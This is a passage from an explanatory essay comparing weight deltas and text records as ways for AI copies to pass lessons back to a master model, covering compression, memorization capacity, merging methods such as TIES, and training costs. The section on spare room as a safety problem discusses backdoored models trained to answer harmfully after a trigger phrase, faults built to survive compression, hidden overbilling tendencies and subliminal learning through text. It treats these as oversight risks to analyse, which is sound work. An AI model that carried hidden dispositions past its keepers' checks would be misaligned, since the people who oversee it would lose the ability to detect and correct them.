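The inequality doesn't account for the computation needed to use the information. *Verification with Transfer* (2026) notes that a recipient can't always use the information it receives. The rules of chess fit on a few pages and determine the best move in every position, but nobody can find that move just by reading them. An instance that practised for a month could return what it learned in a delta, but a master that received only the record of that practice would have to repeat much of the computation.

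The inequality also compares the delta with everything the instance experienced, but the record of that experience may be incomplete. The hospital's transcripts might omit scanned letters that the instance saw, or the hospital might delete the transcripts to protect patients. The delta could then contain information that the record lacks. This seems to me the best form of the bandwidth argument, and it depends more on gaps in the record than on the size of the delta.

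### How far a delta can shrink

If most of a delta's 200 gigabytes are redundant, compressing it heavily should lose little of what the instance learned. *BitDelta* (2024) stores only the sign of each weight change, plus a scale for each matrix. For the changes 0.3, −0.1, 0.2 and −0.4, it would keep the four signs and the average size, 0.25, and restore the changes as 0.25, −0.25, 0.25 and −0.25. It then adjusts the scales so that the compressed model's outputs match those of the original trained model. This preserved most of the benefit of training in models with 7 to 70 billion weights. In the running example, it would reduce a full delta to about 12.5 gigabytes.

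Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further. Their method, TinyLoRA, first finds the main directions of each frozen matrix W by singular value decomposition, W ≈ UΣVᵀ. It then learns a change of the form

ΔW = UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ,

where each P is a fixed random matrix. The program trains only the numbers v₁, v₂ and so on, and many matrices can share them. With 13 such numbers, which take up 26 bytes, reinforcement learning raised a Qwen model's score on school mathematics problems from 76% to 91%. With 120 numbers, the score reached 95%. Training on written solutions worked much less well, reaching 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120. The group reports that this kind of training needs updates 100 to 1,000 times as large to match reinforcement learning.

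26 bytes is too little to hold school mathematics. The group suggests that the model already had the necessary knowledge and mainly learned a different style, such as writing longer solutions. Part of the gain may come only from answer format, since the paper also cites another group's score of 88.2% for the same untrained model on the same test. The average over six mathematics tests is more convincing. It rose from 40.3% to 50.1% when training changed 13 numbers, and to 55.2% when training changed all 7.6 billion weights. Llama models needed about ten times as many numbers as Qwen models, and the group tested only mathematics.

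After a month at the hospital, an instance would know some facts that the master doesn't, so its delta probably wouldn't shrink nearly this far.

### How many bits a weight can store

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much models can store by training them on random data, which can be learned only by memorizing. GPT-style models stored about 3.6 bits per weight. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per weight from experiments with invented facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 in one family of small models.

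Tan, Du and Feng (2026) applied the method to adapters in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*. They trained each adapter on sequences of 64 tokens, with every token chosen at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each token therefore carries 11 bits, and each sequence carries 704. For example, if the trained model could encode a sequence in 100 bits, the adapter must have stored the other 604.

Adapters on a small model stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained parameter, compared with 3.95 when all the weights were trained. On the same model, adapters on the layers that process each token separately stored 1.5 times as much as adapters of the same size on the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. Rank-1 adapters on two Qwen models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per trained parameter.

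The rank-16 adapter in the running example contains 400 million numbers. At 2 bits per number, it could store 100 megabytes, 200 times the size of the compressed record. Even a rank-1 adapter could store about 6 megabytes, or 12 times the record. These are probably underestimates, because the adapters were still storing more when training stopped. An ordinary adapter has ample room for one instance's experience. Space would be tighter in an adapter trained on all 1,000 records, which total 500 megabytes after compression.

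### How much an episode teaches

How much an instance learns also depends on the training method. Supervised training shows the model every token of a correct answer. A reinforcement-learning episode that ends in success or failure supplies at most one bit of information, and it supplies a full bit only when both results are equally likely. If the model succeeds 90% of the time, the average is about 0.47 bits per episode.

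Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* gives an example with 10,000 mathematics problems and 32 attempts at each. The rewards supply at most 320,000 bits in total, while a rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-weight Llama model has 3 million trainable numbers. In the company's experiments, rank-1 adapters learned mathematics by reinforcement learning as well as full training did.

Episodes are also getting longer. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay estimates that training on long chains of reasoning yields less than one bit per 10,000 tokens, and that the longest tasks might yield less than one bit per million. If the hospital instance used 10,000 tokens per claim, its record would cover 100 claims. Their outcomes would supply at most 100 bits, while the text would contain about 3 million bits.

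Those 100 bits could still be very useful, because knowing whether a claim succeeded matters more than knowing how someone worded a letter. The essay makes a similar point about hastily written internet comments. It also notes that a graded reward could supply more than one bit, and that a model may not learn everything in its training data.

Tan and colleagues tested what this means for particular facts. They planted secret codes in the training data of a small Qwen model and trained the same kind of adapter in two ways. Supervised training stored 92% of the information in two-digit codes and 60% of the information in eight-digit codes. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that scores several attempts at each question, stored none, because the model had almost no correct guesses to learn from. For a two-digit code that appeared 64 times in the data, at most ten of the model's 1,536 guesses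 were right.

GRPO did store some information about answers the model often produced. On three-digit addition, it stored about 57 bits specific to its 2,000 training examples, compared with about 193 for supervised training at the same accuracy. Still, if an instance were trained only on whether its claims succeeded, its weight delta would probably lack the fact that dates before March are wrong, unless the instance had guessed this while working. A written lesson could convey the fact in a few dozen bits.

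### Spare room as a safety problem

A rank-16 adapter that can hold 200 times the hospital's record can also carry back information nobody meant to return. Drexler proposed limiting a learning system's capacity by making it as small as possible, in order to remove plans aimed at the outside world even if nobody could find them. He acknowledged that a hostile system might hide a plan inside structures it needs for its task, but thought a capable compressor could replace those structures with new, simpler ones.

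The keepers could apply the same idea by limiting the size of the deltas they accept. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Quantized Delta Weight Is Safety Keeper*, tested something close to this by applying BitDelta to models with planted faults. They trained four chat models on 100 harmful requests that contained a trigger phrase and were paired with harmful answers, and on 100 harmful requests paired with safe answers. To measure how much capability compression removed, they trained other copies on ordinary instructions and gave them a trivia test. The figures are percentages.

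| Model | Harmful answers after trigger, full delta | Harmful answers after trigger, one-bit delta | Trivia accuracy, full delta | Trivia accuracy, one-bit delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 47 | 0 | 63.9 | 57.6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 65 | 1 | 66.5 | 59.9 |
| Qwen2-7B | 76 | 16 | 63.9 | 63.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 66 | 64 | 50.6 | 49.6 |

Compression almost eliminated the fault in both Llama models but hardly changed it in Mistral. The group thinks this is because Mistral's safety depends on a fixed prompt, which makes it easy for training to override. Compressing the whole model instead of the delta gave almost no protection.

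Lack of capacity probably doesn't explain these results. One bit for each of 7 billion weights is 7 billion bits, far more than a trigger phrase needs. Rounding every weight change to the same size probably disrupted weakly learned behaviour. An attacker who expected the rounding might train a fault to survive it.

A cap would have to be much smaller to exclude a simple fault by size alone. Specifying one of the about 60 million possible five-character codes made of letters and digits takes 26 bits, and TinyLoRA's 13 numbers take up 208 bits. Those numbers can change the weights only in a few fixed ways, so they might not be able to make a master approve claims with a particular code. But those few changes were enough for mathematics because the model already had most of the skill. An equally small update could bring out a harmful disposition that the master already almost has.

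Earlier results suggest the same, since training low-rank adapters was enough to bring out a misaligned persona and pass on a liking for cats. But a lower rank limited how much Bakman's models could hide. A cap should therefore work better against a long list of hidden facts than against a general tendency to overbill.

### Guarantees from small updates

A very small delta does allow one kind of mathematical guarantee. If C bits can describe the delta, there are at most 2^C possible deltas of that length, and with few candidates it's unlikely that any of them does well on many examples by luck. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, turned this into a lower limit on a model's accuracy on new problems. Leaving out some smaller terms, accuracy on new problems is unlikely to fall below accuracy on m training problems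 by more than about

√(C ln 2 / 2m).

If the hospital instance learned from 10,000 claims, a guarantee to within ten percentage points would require a delta of no more than about 290 bits, or 36 bytes. A 0.8-gigabyte adapter is far too large for the formula to give any guarantee.

Zhu's group let a model learn with a rank-64 adapter, trained a TinyLoRA version to imitate it, and rounded the result, which made the updates small enough for useful guarantees. The updates became 14,796 times as compressible on average and kept 84–97% of the performance. The keepers could let instances learn freely and compress their deltas in the same way before accepting them, much as Drexler suggested compressing a specialist again after its training. But in the experiments described earlier, imitating a model's full probabilities also passed on triggered refusals, so this kind of compression isn't a reliable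 filter.

The guarantee also covers only average accuracy on problems like those in training, so it does not apply to new kinds of claims. If the instance approves every claim with one rare billing code, its average accuracy may hardly change.

### A size cap or a text-only rule

A text-only rule restricts the form of what the instance returns but not the amount, so without a size cap it does very little to limit how much information reaches the master. A million tokens of text contain thousands of times as much information as TinyLoRA's 13 numbers, and subliminal learning shows that some of the information in text can affect the master without a reader noticing.

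The advantage of text is that people can check its contents. The office-task library's 6,000 bits would fit into 375 two-byte numbers, but only the text version would let a person find a bad rule by reading and delete it.

The keepers could combine the two rules by accepting only short text. This would be closer to Drexler's idea than either rule alone, and it would leave an instance less room to hide a pattern in its choice of words. Someone would also have to decide which of the hospital's lessons to include, and the lessons that only one hospital needs would probably be cut first.

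## What retraining costs and what merging loses

Short records are also cheaper to learn from, because the cost of training grows with the amount of text. A common rule estimates the number of arithmetic operations as

C ≈ 6ND

for a model with N weights trained on D tokens. To read one token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per weight. Working out the gradients takes about four more operations per weight, which makes six.

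### The price of one update

The master in the running example has 10¹¹ weights, and its 1,000 instances return 10⁹ tokens, so training on their records takes 6 × 10²⁰ operations. An Nvidia H100, a graphics processor (GPU) widely used for training, can sustain about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. One H100 would need about 420 hours, and 64 of them would finish in under seven.

Digital Citizen reports that the price of renting an H100 was just under $2 an hour in January 2026 and has since risen to nearly $3. At $3, the update costs about $1,250. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, found higher prices at Amazon, Google and Microsoft in September 2026, from $6.88 to $14.24 per GPU-hour, which would put the update at $2,900 to $5,900.

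Building a new master from random weights might take 10¹³ tokens, 10,000 times as many as an update. That would use 4.2 million GPU-hours and cost $12.5 million. People who call retraining expensive and people who call it cheap may both be right, because the first group means rebuilding the master and the second means updating it.

Merging doesn't by itself reduce the computation an update takes, because each instance has to train on its own million tokens, and 1,000 such runs take the same 6 × 10²⁰ operations in total. Training only an adapter saves about a third of that, since the program needs no gradients for the frozen weights, but the keepers could train the master through an adapter too. The merge itself is quick. At 10 gigabytes a second, a machine could read all 1,000 rank-16 adapters in 80 seconds, or 1,000 full deltas in five and a half hours. Merging therefore saves the keepers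 money mainly when someone else pays for the instances' training, as phone owners do, or when the instances would have trained anyway to get better at their jobs.

### Keeping what the master already knew

Training on new material can overwrite what a model learned earlier. The usual remedy is replay, which mixes some of the old material into each new round of training.

*In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to update published models that store each weight in 4 bits, as one of 16 levels multiplied by a shared scale. Many exact values round to the same level. The method changes a weight only within the range that rounds to its stored level, so anyone can recover the published file exactly by rounding again. Liu, Lu and colleagues argue that the main burden of updating a model in service is redoing the tests and approvals that refer to that file, and that GPU time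 matters less. The method preserves the file, but the old test results can't be assumed to hold, because the updated model behaves differently from the published one.

Researchers taught a model with 1.7 billion weights six sets of 500 facts, one set after another. After the five later updates, the model's recall of the first set had fallen to 19.3% of its original level. When each update also replayed half of every earlier set, recall was 84.8% of the original level. The researchers also replayed general text, and found that reusing one fixed sample was worse than using none, because the model memorized it.

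In two runs with replay and occasional re-rounding, a model with 8 billion weights kept at least 92.8% of what it had learned from each earlier set. One run took 7.3 hours on a single consumer graphics card. But the model got worse at learning. In that run, it recalled 76.1% of the first set just after learning it, but only 37.6% of the sixth. Its score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, fell by 13.7 points, 8.2 of them during training on the first set. A model trained without the rounding limits lost 14.5 points, so the limits don't seem to have caused the drop.

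Replay also adds to the cost. The table shows what a year of monthly updates would cost in the running example, at $3 per GPU-hour.

| Monthly training material | Tokens in a year | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New records only | 12 billion | 5,000 | $15,000 |
| New records and half of all earlier ones | 45 billion | 18,750 | $56,000 |
| All records so far, starting from θ0 each time | 78 billion | 32,500 | $98,000 |
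| Everything, starting from random weights each time | 120 trillion | 50 million | $150 million |

Starting from θ0 is the method that lets keepers delete a bad lesson cleanly, and it costs less than twice as much as replay. If the keepers updated the master every day and still replayed half of all earlier records each time, they would train on 1.1 trillion tokens a year, which would cost about $1.4 million. Nearly all of those tokens would be repeats, so the keepers would probably replay a much smaller share of the earlier records.

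Merging can also cause forgetting. A delta learned from hospital bills can overwrite what the master learned about patents, whether the training happened at the hospital or in the keepers' data centre. Keepers who hold only deltas have no old records to replay, so they must rely on each instance to keep training on general material while it learns.

Both channels also need more safety training and new tests after each update. At the rate that worked in the chemistry experiment, one safety sample for every 20 new ones, the safety training would add only about 21 GPU-hours. Reviewing the records could cost far more than training on them, since the 50,000 hours of reading estimated earlier would cost $1.5 million at $30 an hour. Merging avoids that expense, but the keepers have to screen 1,000 deltas by running models that contain them.

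### Pooled data against averaged adapters

Merging saves little computing, so the amount of learning it loses matters. *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction* (Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) directly compares pooled data, averaged adapters and merged text. An AI agent wrote abstracts for research papers and made charts from data. For each kind of work, five people corrected the agent on 20 tasks. The agent didn't learn during these sessions.

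The group then tried three ways of combining what the five people had taught. They trained one adapter on everyone's data, teaching the model to prefer the corrected version to the agent's first attempt. They also trained a separate adapter for each person and averaged the five. Finally, they had a language model turn each person's corrections into written notes and merge the notes. The table shows the change in success rate on new tasks, in percent, compared with an agent that had learned nothing. Shared criteria are those that most of the other users also applied, and personal criteria are the rest.

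| Task and criteria | One model, pooled data | Averaged adapters | Merged text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing, shared | −4.7 | 0.0 | −4.4 |
| Writing, personal | +3.5 | +3.2 | +1.3 |
| Writing, overall | −2.3 | +1.0 | −2.7 |
| Charts, shared | +3.6 | +3.6 | +2.9 |
| Charts, personal | +2.7 | +1.8 | −0.5 |
| Charts, overall | +3.3 | +3.1 | +1.1 |

On charts, averaging kept almost all the benefit of training on the pooled data. On writing, only averaging improved the agent. The differences are small, each task had five users, and the group didn't test for significance, so the results are weak evidence that averaging is better. They do suggest that averaging a few adapters needn't lose much.

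Wang and colleagues think writing improved less because the agent already wrote good abstracts. They also suspect that corrections collected while an agent isn't learning go out of date once training changes it. That would affect any master that trains on a month-old record.

Merged text did worst on both tasks, which is surprising given the large gains in Federation over Text. This may be because the agents were learning different kinds of things. A technique for solving equations is useful to everyone, but people in this study had conflicting preferences, such as whether to use numbered points. Leaving lessons as text also adds input tokens every time an agent reads them. In a related test, agents that had learned through their weights needed 62.6% fewer input tokens for writing and 88.3% fewer for charts than agents that relied on notes. Retraining a master on records gives the same reduction.

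In *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, McClendon (2026) made a similar comparison with agents that use simulated apps. He trained one copy of an 8-billion-parameter model on easy tasks, another on harder ones, and a third on both. The original model completed 6.6% of 168 test tasks. The two specialists completed 12.5% and 13.7%, two merges of the specialists completed 14.3% and 15.5%, and the model trained on both sets completed 16.1%. The differences among the trained models were too small to be significant.

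The jointly trained model did score higher on a finer measure, the share of each task's checks that an agent passed. It averaged 0.54, while the merges averaged 0.45 and 0.46. The merges scored closer to the average of the two specialists than to the better specialist on each task. McClendon warns against reading much into this, since he trained each model only once and the finer measure ranked some models differently. He concludes that developers who can pool their data gain nothing by merging at this scale.

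The loss can also be severe. *To Route or to Adapt?* (2026) averaged four vehicle planners, each trained for different driving conditions. The averaged planner had a mean error of about 22 metres, compared with 17.9 metres for the best single planner and 4.9 metres for one planner trained from scratch on all the data.

### How two correct changes can spoil each other

Suppose a model predicts how many days late an insurer will pay a claim. It adds a weight w1 if the claim went by post and w2 if the insurer is new, and both weights start at 0. Instance A trains only on posted claims to new insurers, which are paid 4 days late. Training raises both weights equally, so its delta is (2, 2). Instance B trains only on posted claims to old insurers, which are paid 1 day early, so its delta is (−1, 0). Each instance now predicts its own claims perfectly.

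The deltas disagree about w1, and researchers call the resulting damage interference. TIES, a widely used merging method, tries to reduce it in three steps, which *Model Merging* (2026) describes:

1. It trims each delta by keeping only the largest changes, often the top 20%, and setting the rest to zero.
2. For each weight, it adds up the remaining changes to see whether the increases or the decreases are larger in total.
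3. It averages only the changes in the winning direction and drops the others.

With so few weights, TIES has nothing to trim. For w1, A's increase of 2 is larger than B's decrease of 1, so TIES drops B's change. Only A changed w2, so TIES keeps that change.

| Method | w1, w2 | New insurer (correct: 4) | Old insurer (correct: −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the deltas | 0.5, 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
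| Sum of the deltas | 1, 2 | 3 | 1 |
| TIES | 2, 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Training on both kinds of claim | −1, 5 | 4 | −1 |

TIES keeps what A learned by discarding what B learned, and the merged model's prediction for old insurers is further off than the untrained model's prediction of 0. Training on both kinds of claim makes every prediction correct, with a w2 of 5, because the combined data shows that the new insurers cause the delay. Neither delta contains that information, since neither instance was trained on both kinds of claim.

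Recent results for TIES are modest. On the driving planners, it did no better than averaging. McClendon found that his two specialists' changes had the same sign at only 51.9% of the weights they both changed, about what chance would give. Where the signs differed, TIES simply kept the larger of two unrelated changes.

*A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) reports more encouraging results for plain addition. General test scores rose steadily as the researchers added more independently trained models, and the merged model could beat every model that went into it. Models merged with TIES scored close to the original model. But these tests measured general ability, so they don't show whether each model's special knowledge survived. *Model Merging* notes that even TIES gets worse as the number of tasks grows.

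Keepers can check for conflict before they merge. *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a measure of how much deltas disagree at each weight. Computing it for a model with 7 billion weights takes about two minutes on an ordinary processor. Identical deltas score zero even if the change they share is harmful, so this check would miss overbilling if every instance had learned it.

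### Adding more writers

Liu and colleagues also had several "writers" train copies of one small model on different facts, then merged the resulting weight changes. They divided a collection of real facts by subject. With two writers, one covered medicine and the other covered everything else. In some tests, each writer could use only its share of the change allowed by the rounding limits, so that the combined changes would stay within them. They made some changes "inert" by also training the writer to keep the model's answers to general text unchanged. The table gives the percentage of facts recalled.

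| Writers | Merge rule | Before merging | After merging | Worst writer after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Average | 94.4 | 20.5 | 20.1 |
| 2 | TIES | 94.4 | 25.6 | 18.8 |
| 2 | Larger change at each weight | 94.4 | 47.3 | 22.2 |
| 2 | Sum, cut back to the limits | 94.4 | 62.3 | 50.9 |
| 2 | Sum of half-room changes | 92.1 | 67.1 | 60.8 |
| 2 | Sum of inert half-room changes | 92.9 | 86.6 | 82.7 |
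| 4 | Sum of quarter-room changes | 94.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 4 | Sum of inert quarter-room changes | 93.6 | 50.7 | 2.6 |
| 8 | Sum of inert eighth-room changes | 94.2 | 2.4 | 0.0 |

Two writers can share a model if they train with the merge in mind, but eight lose almost everything. With four inert writers, the two with the fewest sentences kept 24% and 3% of their facts, while the other two kept 56% each. A hospital with one unusual lesson would be in a similar position to the writers with the fewest sentences.

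The group then gave two writers separate matrices, so that they never changed the same weight. Recall still fell from 94.0% to 69.4%, because each writer's update changed how the model answered the other writer's questions. Rules like TIES resolve conflicts one weight at a time, so they can't repair this interference.

Invented facts that all followed the same sentence patterns were harder still. A single writer trained on all of them recalled 56.1%, but two writers merged once recalled at most 33.3%. Instances in similar billing offices write similar documents, so their deltas may resemble this case.

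*Learning Not To Interfere (2026)* uses a method similar to inert training. Before merging, it trains each specialist to keep its own answers on its own tasks and to match the original model's answers on the other specialists' tasks. In the main tests on image and language models, the best versions of this method beat the strongest alternatives. The method needs sample inputs from the other tasks, but not the correct answers, so the hospital would still have to share some of its material.

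Of the remedies for plain averaging, merging more often, as federated averaging does, helped most. Each new round of training started from the latest average, so a writer could relearn whatever the last merge had damaged. With two writers, recall after each merge rose from 13.2% to 61.1% to 79.7% over three rounds, compared with 20.5% for a single average with the same total training. Four writers reached 39.6% after three rounds, and 77.7% with the training split into six shorter rounds.

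Eight writers reached only 27.2% after six rounds. Keeping the larger change at each weight raised this to 81.3% in three rounds, but at least one writer still lost every fact. Once the average becomes part of the model, the keepers can't remove one writer's contribution by subtracting it. For a month-long job, six rounds would mean testing a new master every five days.

These experiments used a model with 1.7 billion weights and limited every change, so the exact figures won't apply to a larger master with unrestricted deltas. But the results are a reason to doubt that 1,000 deltas from different jobs will merge safely in one step.

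### When the base model changes

If a new base model replaced the master after a year, a company that had kept the records could train the new model on all 12 billion tokens for about $15,000. Deltas usually can't be transferred to a new base model. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) surveys the main merging methods and lists a shared starting model as a condition for several of them, including TIES. A company that had kept only deltas would therefore have to pay for much of the same learning again.

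Storing text costs very little. In the running example, a year of text records takes up 48 gigabytes, a year of rank-16 adapters 9.6 terabytes, and a year of full deltas 2.4 petabytes. At two cents per gigabyte a month, a common price for cloud storage, storing them costs about $1, $190 and $48,000 a month. If the records were video instead of text, the adapters would be cheaper to store than the records.

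Protecting privacy takes more work with text than with deltas, though deltas need protection too. The hospital's records stay sensitive for as long as the company keeps them, so the company has to guard them and find the right passages if a patient asks for deletion. It could delete the records after training, but then it couldn't replay them or use them to train the next master.

### Which channel is cheaper

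For 1,000 text-based copies and monthly updates, records are probably cheaper. Merging would save at most about $1,250 a month in central training, and only if the copies trained anyway. That is little compared with the cost of testing each new master, and replacing the base model even once would use up much of a year's savings. The keepers could also condense a billion tokens of transcripts into 10 million tokens of lessons, which would take about four GPU-hours to train on.

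Returning weight changes is more practical when many copies do the same narrow job, train on hardware that someone else pays for, and send updates every few minutes or hours. Google's phone keyboard is a good example. Frequent merging reduces the loss from averaging, and the data can stay where it was collected. A data centre that ran 1,000 unrelated jobs and merged once a month would have none of these advantages.

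With a million copies each returning a million tokens a month, training on every record would cost about $1.25 million a month. Training on one record in every thousand would cut that to $1,250 but miss most lessons that only one copy had learned. Merging weight changes the copies had already computed would also avoid the $1.25 million cost, but averaging a million of them would shrink the change from each of those lessons to a millionth of its size.
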